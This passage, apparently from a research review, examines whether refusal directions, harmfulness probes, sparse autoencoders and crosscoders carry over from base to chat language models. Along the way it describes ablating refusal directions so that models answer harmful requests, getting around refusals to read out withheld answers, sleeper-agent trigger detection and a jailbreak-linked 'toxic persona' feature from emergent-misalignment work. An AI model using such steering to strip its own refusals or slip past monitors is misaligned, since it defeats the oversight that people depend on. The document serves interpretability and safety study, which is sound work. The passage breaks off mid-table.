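These results seem to conflict with an earlier study of two of the same model pairs. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, adding a refusal direction from the chat model to the base model raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and made the base model refuse harmless requests as well. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had strengthened a mechanism already present in the base models.

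One study copied directions from chat to base, and the other from base to chat. These may have different effects, even though the angle between the two directions is the same either way. In the simple model above, adding the chat direction to either model supplies 0.98k of the refusal component, while adding the base direction supplies 0.20k. If refusal depends on the same axis in both models, the chat direction can work in both while the base direction is too weak for the chat model. So a base model can already have the mechanism for refusing even though subtracting its average activations is a poor way to find it. Kissane and colleagues also scaled their directions by an adjustable factor, which makes a weak direction less of a problem.

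The third base model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data that predate the release of ChatGPT and so should contain none of ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. When Kissane and colleagues steered it with its own refusal direction, it often claimed that it did not understand the request or was not able to help, which they call "incompetent refusal". Both studies detect refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of an answer, and the list that Du and colleagues used includes "I am unable to" and "I don't". A direction can therefore score well as a refusal direction in a base model even if it partly represents not knowing how to help.

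Commenters on the post also questioned whether the newer base models are base models in the usual sense. Qwen2's developers report that its pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. The same may be true of Qwen1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. One comment gives results for Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again of the incompetent kind.

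A base model's refusal rate can thus depend almost entirely on the prompt. To test the first explanation for the failed transfer, researchers could compute the base model's direction under a prompt that makes it refuse most harmful requests, then check whether that direction works better in the chat model.

### Probes for harmful requests

A probe can detect harmful requests in a base model that never refuses them, as long as the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Tsatsos fitted such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developers' chat versions of those models.

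The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested a probe on a type of prompt missing from its training data. For a second test, he trained the probes on all of XSTest and ran them on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic requests and 1,319 that only sound harmful.

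These are the AUCs on the instruction-tuned models:

| Base model | Rotation | XSTest, native probe | XSTest, base model's probe | OR-Bench, native probe | OR-Bench, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34° | 0.899 | 0.872 | 0.735 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24° | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.752 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17° | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17° | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.871 | 0.851 |

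Tsatsos emphasises a different comparison, between the base-model probe's performance on the tuned model and on the base model. From the base model to the tuned model, the probe's AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027 on XSTest, and on OR-Bench it rose in all four families, by 0.011 to 0.053. An auditor who already uses a probe on a base model will care most about this comparison, because it shows that the probe did not get noticeably worse on the tuned model.

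Comparing the base models' probes with the native probes shows how much refitting would have helped. On XSTest, the base models' probes recovered 93–98% of the native probes' AUC above chance. On OR-Bench they recovered 77% in Llama and 81% in Qwen2.5-14B, even though both probes' AUC had gone up. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B they recovered 112% on OR-Bench because the native probe did worse than the base model's probe. This may only mean that 450 XSTest prompts are too poor a basis for choosing the best probe for a different dataset.

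How much a model changes depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out of the main study because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed doesn't show whether the probe would still work after a larger change.

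The biggest limitation is that Tsatsos ran the chat models without their chat template. The probes use the average activation over the last eight tokens, and in normal use several of those tokens would belong to the template unless someone applied the probes to different tokens.

The truthfulness results have the same limitation, because the tuned models also read plain text in those tests. Of the tests described so far, only the refusal tests ran the tuned models with their chat templates, and copying mostly failed there. Repeating the successful tests with chat templates would help show whether refusal is the exception.

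### Words or harmfulness

A classifier that reads only the text of a prompt loses no accuracy when the model changes, because it never uses the model. A probe that responds mostly to certain words might transfer nearly as well, so stable accuracy across models is weak evidence that the probe has found a concept of harmfulness. Researchers also have to compare the probe with a text classifier.

On XSTest, the best text classifier Tsatsos tried, which counts short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728. Probes from the base models, applied to the instruction-tuned models, beat it by 0.14 to 0.21. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640, and the probes' margin ranged from 0.05 in Llama to 0.21 in Qwen2.5-32B. So the probes pick up information besides the words, but in Llama it adds little on OR-Bench.

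The probes' errors support the same conclusion. At their default cutoff, the probes on the base models flagged 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench requests and only 0–3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sound alarming. Ordinary instructions are very easy for the probes to separate from toxic requests. When they replace the alarming-sounding requests as the harmless class, every probe's AUC rises to between 0.944 and 0.998. Du and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, the same collection of ordinary instructions, so the difference between their averages could owe a good deal to vocabulary and style.

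The cutoff doesn't carry over between datasets either. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, on the same base models where he had fitted the probes. Tuning didn't cause this failure, but someone who looked only at a chat model could easily blame tuning for it.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic account of such probes. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones and got at least 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections. Simple classifiers based on word counts also mostly exceeded 95%.

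They then used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent versions, the share flagged fell to between 0 and 17%. The probes had evidently learned how people phrase the requests in these collections. They responded to individual words too, flagging 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. (Some of the substituted requests are odd English, which may account for part of the first result.)

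When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so better probes may be possible. Tsatsos used training prompts with matched vocabulary and separated unseen types of XSTest prompt fairly well. The choice of training data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, although the probes also differed in layer and token position.

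Wang and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models. They fitted a separate probe on each, so this is a test of refitting and not of copying. On harmful requests from an unfamiliar collection, the probes' accuracy was:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

They describe the instruction-tuned models as marginally better, but their figures show this only for Gemma. More importantly, tuning makes little difference. If probes learn the same shortcuts before and after tuning, a probe trained on the base model can rely on those shortcuts in the chat model and appear to transfer successfully.

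These low accuracies overstate the problem in one respect. The unfamiliar collection contains only harmful requests, so accuracy is the share of them that the probe flags at a fixed cutoff, and 34% is not worse than guessing. A probe could rank harmful requests well above harmless ones and still have near-zero accuracy if all its scores had shifted. Tsatsos found this kind of shift between XSTest and OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a fixed cutoff fails on new data, but weaker evidence that the probes have no useful information about it.

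### Answers that the tuned model withholds

Probes can also test whether tuning removes information or only stops a model from stating it. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) examines numbers that chat models often decline to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these quantities are ill-defined, and the study tests only whether a probe can predict a model's numbers, not whether those numbers are true.

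Shrivastava and Holtzman put the questions to three base models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B. They also gave each model a neutral sentence, consisting of "This document describes" and the name of the country, occupation or person, and recorded the activation at its last token. For each question, they fitted a linear regression to predict the base model's answers from these activations. They then applied the regression unchanged to the chat model's activations on the same neutral sentence, and compared its predictions with the numbers the chat model gave once they had got around its refusals.

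On many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a native probe did. Results were best for questions about countries and much worse for questions about political figures and invented names, where native probes often did poorly too. Where both probes fail, there may be nothing for tuning to preserve, so it would be wrong to count these cases as failures of transfer.

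The successes have several possible explanations. Correlation, like AUC, ignores a constant offset, so a probe whose predictions are all exactly 20 points too high still gets a perfect correlation. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the layer with the highest correlation on the evaluation data, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Many attributes of countries are correlated, so a probe could predict a model's answers about one attribute from the representation of another, such as wealth. The base model's probe would then transfer because the representation of wealth persisted, even if the activations did not represent the withheld number.

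Shrivastava and Holtzman also ran an experiment that bears on whether the chat models use the information. They had the models compare pairs, for example two occupations, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations in Gemma 2 9B, this ranking correlated above 0.7 with the values from the native probes. These were also the two attributes on which the base models' probes had transferred best. One would expect this agreement if the model used the same representation for both tasks, but it is hard to be sure without changing that representation and observing the answers.

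For deception, Tsatsos cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears. They detected the trigger with a direction computed from a pair of contrasting prompts. These directions worked well across sleeper agents with different hidden goals but the same base model, and did not work across base models. The successful transfer was between tuned versions of one base model, as it was for the refusal direction that carried over from the SFT model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transfer would be harder for a deception probe fitted on the base model before any such training, because the behaviour it is meant to detect may not exist there yet.

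## Sparse autoencoders trained on base models

A probe covers one concept and can be refitted on a new model with a few hundred labelled prompts, but an SAE covers tens of thousands of features and takes far more compute to replace. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, nearly all trained on the base versions. The work took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Researchers who study the chat versions would therefore like to use these SAEs without retraining them.

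### From an activation to a list of features

The SAE described earlier keeps its list of features short with a penalty. Many newer ones are TopK SAEs, which instead allow exactly k features to be active at a time. A TopK SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

1. It subtracts a constant vector from x and multiplies the result by an encoder matrix, which (after adding another constant) gives one score per feature.
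2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction in activation space and adds everything up.

In symbols,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is the list of feature strengths and x̂ the rebuilt activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖².

In an invented example, activations are two-dimensional, k = 1, and both constants are zero. The SAE has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and it scores an activation by its dot product with each direction. On some piece of text, the base model's activation is (3, 4), so the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only C, which has the highest score, and reconstructs the activation exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

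Suppose that tuning changes the activation on the same text to (3, 1). The scores are now 3, 1 and 2.6, so the SAE keeps A and rebuilds (3, 0). This leaves a squared error of 1, compared with the activation's squared length of 10. The base SAE still reconstructs the tuned model's activation fairly well, but it uses a different feature. Someone who had learned from the base model that C marks this kind of text would no longer find C active.

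### Two measures of transfer

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with that of a trivial guess:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and at 1 the SAE does no better than always answering x̄. It can also be well above 1.

The other measure is based on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces x with x̂ in the middle of the computation, lets the model continue, and records its loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. To put this on a scale, the researcher also records the loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

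loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

where L_clean is the loss of the untouched model. FVU counts every error in the activation, while this measure counts only errors that affect the next token.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, used both measures. They took three pairs of base and chat models, trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model, and then swapped the SAEs within each pair. All the text came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, with no chat template. These are their results on the chat models, with explained variance converted to FVU:

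| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss (clean → with SAE) | Loss recovered | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 39% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 2.99 → 3.42 | 95.75% | 24% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 2.99 → 3.23 | 97.64% | 41% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 3.13 → 3.19 | 99.40% | 21% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 3.13 → 10.12 | 25.32% | 1,599% |

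On Mistral, the base SAE comes within 0.16 points of the native one in loss recovered. This is weak evidence of near-perfect transfer, because high scores are very easy to get on this metric. Replacing the activation with zeros gives Mistral a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens, so any SAE that leaves the model roughly working will score in the high nineties. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

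The added loss is more informative. It is 0.10 with the base SAE and 0.08 with the native one. The two SAEs still differ little, but both can add a lot of loss. On answers that the Mistral chat model had written to instructions, the clean loss was 0.16. The native SAE raised it to 0.46 and the base SAE to 0.49, about three times the original, yet both recovered over 97% of the loss by the formula.

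On Qwen, the base SAE adds less loss than the native one but leaves far more of the variance unexplained. Reporting only one of these measures would be a mistake, because they rank the two SAEs in opposite order.

The base SAE clearly failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where its error was about 16 times as large as the error from always predicting the average activation. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions, which is unusually large for such a pair. Their explanation is plausible, but one failing pair isn't enough to determine how large a difference makes a base SAE fail.

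All of these figures also leave out the activations with extreme lengths, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the marker that begins a text and at line breaks. Including them raises the base SAE's FVU from 39% to 68% on Mistral and from 41% to 260% on Qwen. This can be fixed with little extra training. After further training on 5 million tokens of the Mistral chat model's activations, the base SAE had an FVU of 35%, compared with 31% for the SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The researchers did not check whether the adjusted features were still as easy to interpret.

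Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 answers that the chat model wrote. Base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. These new features would make FVU worse without raising the loss much.

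Their native SAEs may not have been the best reference. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining documents placed between Gemma's chat markers. An SAE trained on actual conversations might have widened the gap.

### How much of the loss comes from tuning

When someone applies a base SAE to a chat model in use, the model is new to the SAE and usually the text is too. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these two changes. They worked with the base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At three depths in each base model they trained a TopK SAE on 2 billion tokens of web text, with 65,536 features and k = 100. Then they measured FVU under three conditions:

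| Activations from | Text | Change in FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | web pages | (starting point) |
| Base model | conversations | about 5% worse |
| Chat model | conversations | a further 2–3% worse |

Reconstruction gets 7–8% worse in total, and only about a third of that comes from the tuned weights. The rest would occur even if nobody had tuned the model, simply because the SAE saw few conversations in training. (The paper gives percentages without specifying whether they are points of FVU or relative increases. The split is about the same either way.)

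The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs, so the gap might have been wider with equal training. However, the chat SAEs had the advantage of being trained on conversations. An SAE trained on a base model's activations over conversations would show how much of the 9% comes from the text alone, but Galichin and colleagues did not include one.

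The Qwen2.5 models barely got worse under any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which makes the base model more like its chat version. The same doesn't seem to be true of every Qwen model, since the base SAE for Qwen1.5 0.5B left 41% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24% for the native one.

### Similar quality from different features

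Kissane and colleagues concluded that base and chat activations are often extremely similar. Galichin and colleagues studied the cases where they are not. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the depth in the model.

On them they computed two ratios. The explained ratio is

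ER = mean ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / mean ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

A value below 1 means the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. In the example with features A, B and C, ER is 1/9 ≈ 0.11 and the intersection ratio is 0/2 = 0.

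In the real models, ER was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, intersection ratios in this range mean that the two models share 18 to 67 features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning works mostly through feature drift, in which existing features become active on different inputs.

Both ratios are weaker evidence than they may appear. For the same SAE error, ER looks better the further apart the two activations are. If the activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, their squared difference is 2(1 − 0.9) = 20% of the squared length, so an ER of 0.5 means that the SAE's squared error is 10% of the squared length. At a cosine of 0.5, the squared difference is 100% of the squared length, and the same ER means an error of 50%.

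The intersection ratio has no baseline. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens where the activations differ, and a TopK SAE can activate different features after a modest change in its input, as in the example. A baseline would measure how many features two activations from the base model share when they are equally far apart. The activations are similar on the other 83–87% of tokens, which probably explains most of the transfer on ordinary text.

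### Choosing the features for refusal

The refusal experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it tests the features by changing the model's behaviour. It uses Gemma 2 2B and a single SAE, trained on the base model.

Galichin and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through both versions of the model and recorded which SAE features were active just before the answer. For each version, they listed the 64 features whose activity was most elevated on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features appeared on both lists.

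For each list, they then found the combination of the 64 feature directions that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction. They allowed no negative weights. Finally, they added each combination to the chat model's activations on harmless requests, or removed it from the activations on harmful ones.

| | 64 features chosen on the chat model | 64 features chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
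| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |
| Harmful requests answered safely after removing it | about 10% | about 70% |

Without intervention, the model answered all the harmful requests safely. Removing the features chosen on the chat model worked about as well as removing the refusal direction.

Both columns use the same SAE, so its reconstruction quality cannot explain the difference. The base SAE already contained features that control refusal in the chat model, but selecting features with the base model's activations produced a largely different set. Good reconstruction is therefore a reason to keep a base SAE's dictionary, but not to trust feature labels or selections made on the base model. For example, most of the 64 "refusal features" picked on Gemma's base version would be the wrong ones to monitor in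 the chat version.

The experiment makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The length of a best-fitting combination is its target's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. If Galichin and colleagues added the combinations at their fitted lengths, the one from the base model supplied only 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12 of the refusal direction, compared with 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26 for the other. In that case, the base model's list had both a worse angle and a shorter vector in the addition test. Removal does not depend on length, and in that test the base model's list had some effect, though a much smaller one than the other list.

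The prompts also differed. The chat model's activations came from the last token of its template, and the base model's came from a line break after the request. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different places in the prompt, as with the refusal directions that Du and colleagues copied from base models.

The base model's list is also better than chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a combination of 64 random directions could typically reach a cosine of only about √(64/2304) = 0.17, even with negative weights allowed. Running the steering tests on such a random list would have been useful.

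Limiting the combination to 64 features is a severe restriction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares two sets of complete SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B: the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on the base model, and the same SAEs after further training on a large collection of conversations. The base SAEs rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86 and the adapted ones with 0.98. This reduces the angle between the rebuilt and original directions from 31° to 11°, and the part of the squared length that the SAE misses from 26% to 4%, a larger improvement than the paper's description of slightly higher fidelity suggests.

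This problem is hard to detect with the usual measures. On ordinary documents, at the layer where the refusal direction works best, the base and adapted SAEs both recovered 99% of the loss. On harmful requests in the chat template, the base SAE recovered 110%, because the model predicted the users' words better with the SAE than without it. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B. They point out that post-training doesn't train a model to predict what users write, so its loss on those tokens has little to do with how well the model works.

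Much of the difference between 0.86 and 0.98 may come from the conversations rather than the tuned model. Galichin and colleagues cite a second study by Kissane's group, in which SAEs trained on a base model could approximate refusal directions if their training text focused on chat. Changing the text first may be worthwhile for someone without the budget to train new SAEs.

### New features, or old ones in new places

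Galichin and colleagues see refusal as a case where tuning reuses what the base model already had. Other researchers look for features that tuning adds. One of their main tools is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. The "SAE-like dictionary" that Minder and colleagues trained on both versions of Gemma 2 2B is a crosscoder.

A crosscoder takes the base and chat activations on the same text and computes one shared strength f for each feature. But every feature has two directions, d_base and d_chat, and the crosscoder uses each to rebuild the activation of the corresponding model. If only the chat model uses a feature, the length of d_base should go to zero. The usual score is

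Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0.5 for one that both models use equally, and 0 for one found only in the base model.

Minder and colleagues first trained a crosscoder with the original method and found 3,176 features with Δ above 0.9, but most were not specific to the chat model. The cause is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each feature and can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

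In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty deletes a direction that the base model uses weakly. Suppose f = 1, and a concept has size 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises

(size − d)² + λd

The best length is d = size − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, d is 0 in the base model and 0.7 in the chat model, so Δ = 1. The concept looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

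In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If each has one direction of length 1, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single shared feature with two directions of length 1 has the same penalty and gives the same reconstruction, so the training loss doesn't favor it. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only pairs with identical directions.

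To detect such cases, they measured how much of a feature's chat direction is present in each model. For each model, they found the multiple β of f·d_chat that best fits the activations over many tokens, then divided β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3.

Their solution is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalize the length of feature directions. Weak base directions can then survive, and splitting a concept into two features takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The retrained crosscoder had almost none of the false features and more of the real ones. Besides the refusal features mentioned earlier, the real ones included one for false information and one for personal questions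 to the model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives an example in which the false-information feature is strongly active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on the claim that it is in Paris.

They also tried a simpler method, an SAE trained on the difference between the chat and base activations. To compare it with the crosscoder, they fed base activations from layer 13 into the remaining layers of the chat model, which makes the output differ from the chat model's normal output. They then added each dictionary's reconstruction of the activation difference and measured how much of the output gap closed. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% when added alone, so the crosscoder had left out a good deal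 that matters for behaviour.

The difference SAE has an advantage in this test, because it trains on exactly the quantity that the test asks for. Still, the result is another case where reconstruction quality is a poor guide. The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its training data, and an SAE trained on the chat model alone explained 91%. Yet when Dumas and colleagues used only the features most specific to the chat model, the difference SAE closed 40–60% of the gap and the other SAE 10–20%. (The difference SAE had more such features, but a much smaller version of it also did better than the chat SAE.)

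These findings conflict less with feature drift than they seem to, because the two groups of researchers count new features differently. Suppose a base model has a "caution" direction that is active on safety warnings, and tuning makes it active on harmful requests too. An SAE trained on the base model will reconstruct the new activity with its old caution feature, which Galichin and colleagues would count as drift. On harmful requests, the direction is active in the chat model but not in the base model, so a crosscoder can best reconstruct both models' activations with a chat-only feature. Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to do this when a chat model reuses a concept in a new context.

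Researchers could settle part of the dispute by checking whether the directions of the chat-only features already exist in an SAE trained on the base model. For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, most of the direction may already be there, since the complete base SAEs could reconstruct about three quarters of its squared length. Tuning may have added the remaining quarter, or the base model may have had it all along but the SAEs' training text rarely brought it out.

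### An SAE from the base version of GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses an SAE trained on a base model to study what happens when GPT-4o is fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field. The resulting models also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

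They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the post-trained model before and after fine-tuning on the bad advice. They ranked the features by how much their activity on 44 test questions increased after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original post-trained model with each feature and kept the 10 that controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. Adding the most effective feature made the original model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the behaviour.

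This procedure avoids the mistake that the Gemma experiment exposes, because the OpenAI researchers selected the features on the post-trained models and confirmed them by steering. They also checked the strongest feature's label in both the base and post-trained models. When the base model processes pretraining text, the feature activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the post-trained model processes conversations, the feature activates most on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and on passages that users have flagged as offensive.

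In a further test, the feature's peak activity separated jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive character from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. The base model's text alone would have suggested a similar name, but they had to look at the post-trained model to know that.

The method depended on knowing which behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues had questions that brought out the bad behaviour and a grader that could score it. They acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage over a realistic audit.

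Dumas and colleagues tried the same idea on Gemma 2 2B, looking for features of a base SAE that were more active in the chat model than in the base model. They found nothing they could interpret. The possible reasons they give include skipping the steering step, using an SAE that was too small or undertrained, and interference from template tokens. They also suspect that a base model and its chat version may differ too much for this to work. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used a base SAE, but both models they compared had already been through post-training, so they shared most of what distinguishes a chat model from a base model.

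## Steering across training stages and model families

Refitting a steering method on each new model avoids the problems of a copied vector, because each model is steered with its own vector. But the method may still not work on the new model, and researchers have often tested methods on only a few models. For example, the original results for DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, covered only Llama 1. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models and two other steering methods on 36. The models come from 14 families and have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

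### DoLa and a scoring error

DoLa steers a model by adjusting its output probabilities. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that takes an activation from any layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns only the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. This gives the probabilities that the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Let q_L be the last layer's probabilities. At each token, DoLa

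1. picks the earlier layer P whose probabilities q_P differ most from q_L,
2. discards every token x for which q_L(x) is less than α times the highest probability in q_L, and
3. scores the remaining tokens by F(x) = log(q_L(x) / q_P(x)) and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters mostly in the later layers, so the probability of a true answer should grow by a larger factor between layer P and the last layer than that of a common misconception. In an invented example, the misconception goes from 0.30 to 0.40 and the truth from 0.05 to 0.35. The unsteered model would give the misconception, which has the higher final probability. But the misconception grows by a factor of 1.33 and the truth by a factor of 7, so if only these two tokens remain, DoLa gives the truth a probability of 7/8.33 = 0.84.

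These are the shares of TruthfulQA questions on which each model gave the correct option the highest probability:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
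| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

DoLa clearly helped Llama 7B, probably helped Pythia, and had no effect or did some harm elsewhere. The small differences don't mean much, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, which gives a score near 0.3 a standard error of about 0.016. The baseline for Qwen 2 7B is also lower in the paper's appendix than in its main results, and DoLa helps slightly against the lower baseline.

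If anything, the table overstates DoLa's benefit, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the candidate layers and α using scores on the same questions. Even the gain in Llama 7B depends on the choice of α. It appears with α = 0, which discards no tokens, but with α = 0.1, the value in the original study, the score is 0.255, compared with 0.257 without DoLa.

Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring error in the original study. An answer of several tokens is usually scored by adding up their log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total. The original study skipped the softmax and added up the values of F, which turned out to be positive. If F is 2 for every token, a ten-token answer scores 20 and a six-token answer scores 12, regardless of their content. This scoring favors the correct answer whenever it is the longest.

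To measure the effect, Da Silva and colleagues gave the unsteered models a similar bias towards long answers, without contrasting layers. Llama 7B's score rose from 0.257 to 0.318, the same as with correctly computed DoLa. In all seven smaller models, the bias alone did at least as well as DoLa. Correcting the error did not change Llama 7B's gain in the table, but it reduced the gain on a second measure, the share of probability on true answers. That share was 0.41 without DoLa, 0.64 with DoLa as originally scored, and 0.52 after the correction.

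Da Silva and colleagues suspect that DoLa fails because true and false answers become likely at the same layer. Suppose both answers in the earlier example have a probability of 0.001 at layer P. The ratios are then 400 and 350, so DoLa ranks the answers as the last layer does. This could explain the flat results, but Da Silva and colleagues describe Llama 7B and Pythia the same way, and DoLa worked on those models.

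All ten models are base models, so DoLa can fail on a new model even without instruction tuning. Someone who tried it only on a chat model could easily blame the tuning for the failure.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods compress the examples in a prompt into a vector. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model usually completes the pattern. Both methods are meant to produce the same behaviour from a prompt without examples.

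A function vector comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. To build a function vector for capitals, a researcher

1. averages each head's output at the last token over many prompts with ten correct examples,
2. shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task, replaces one head's output with its average, and records how much the correct answer's probability rises,
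3. adds up the averages of the n heads with the largest effects, and
4. adds this sum to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a prompt with no examples.

A task vector, which is simpler, is the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with five examples. The researcher uses it to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt with no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and other languages. They compared each steered model with its own accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of that accuracy:

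| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
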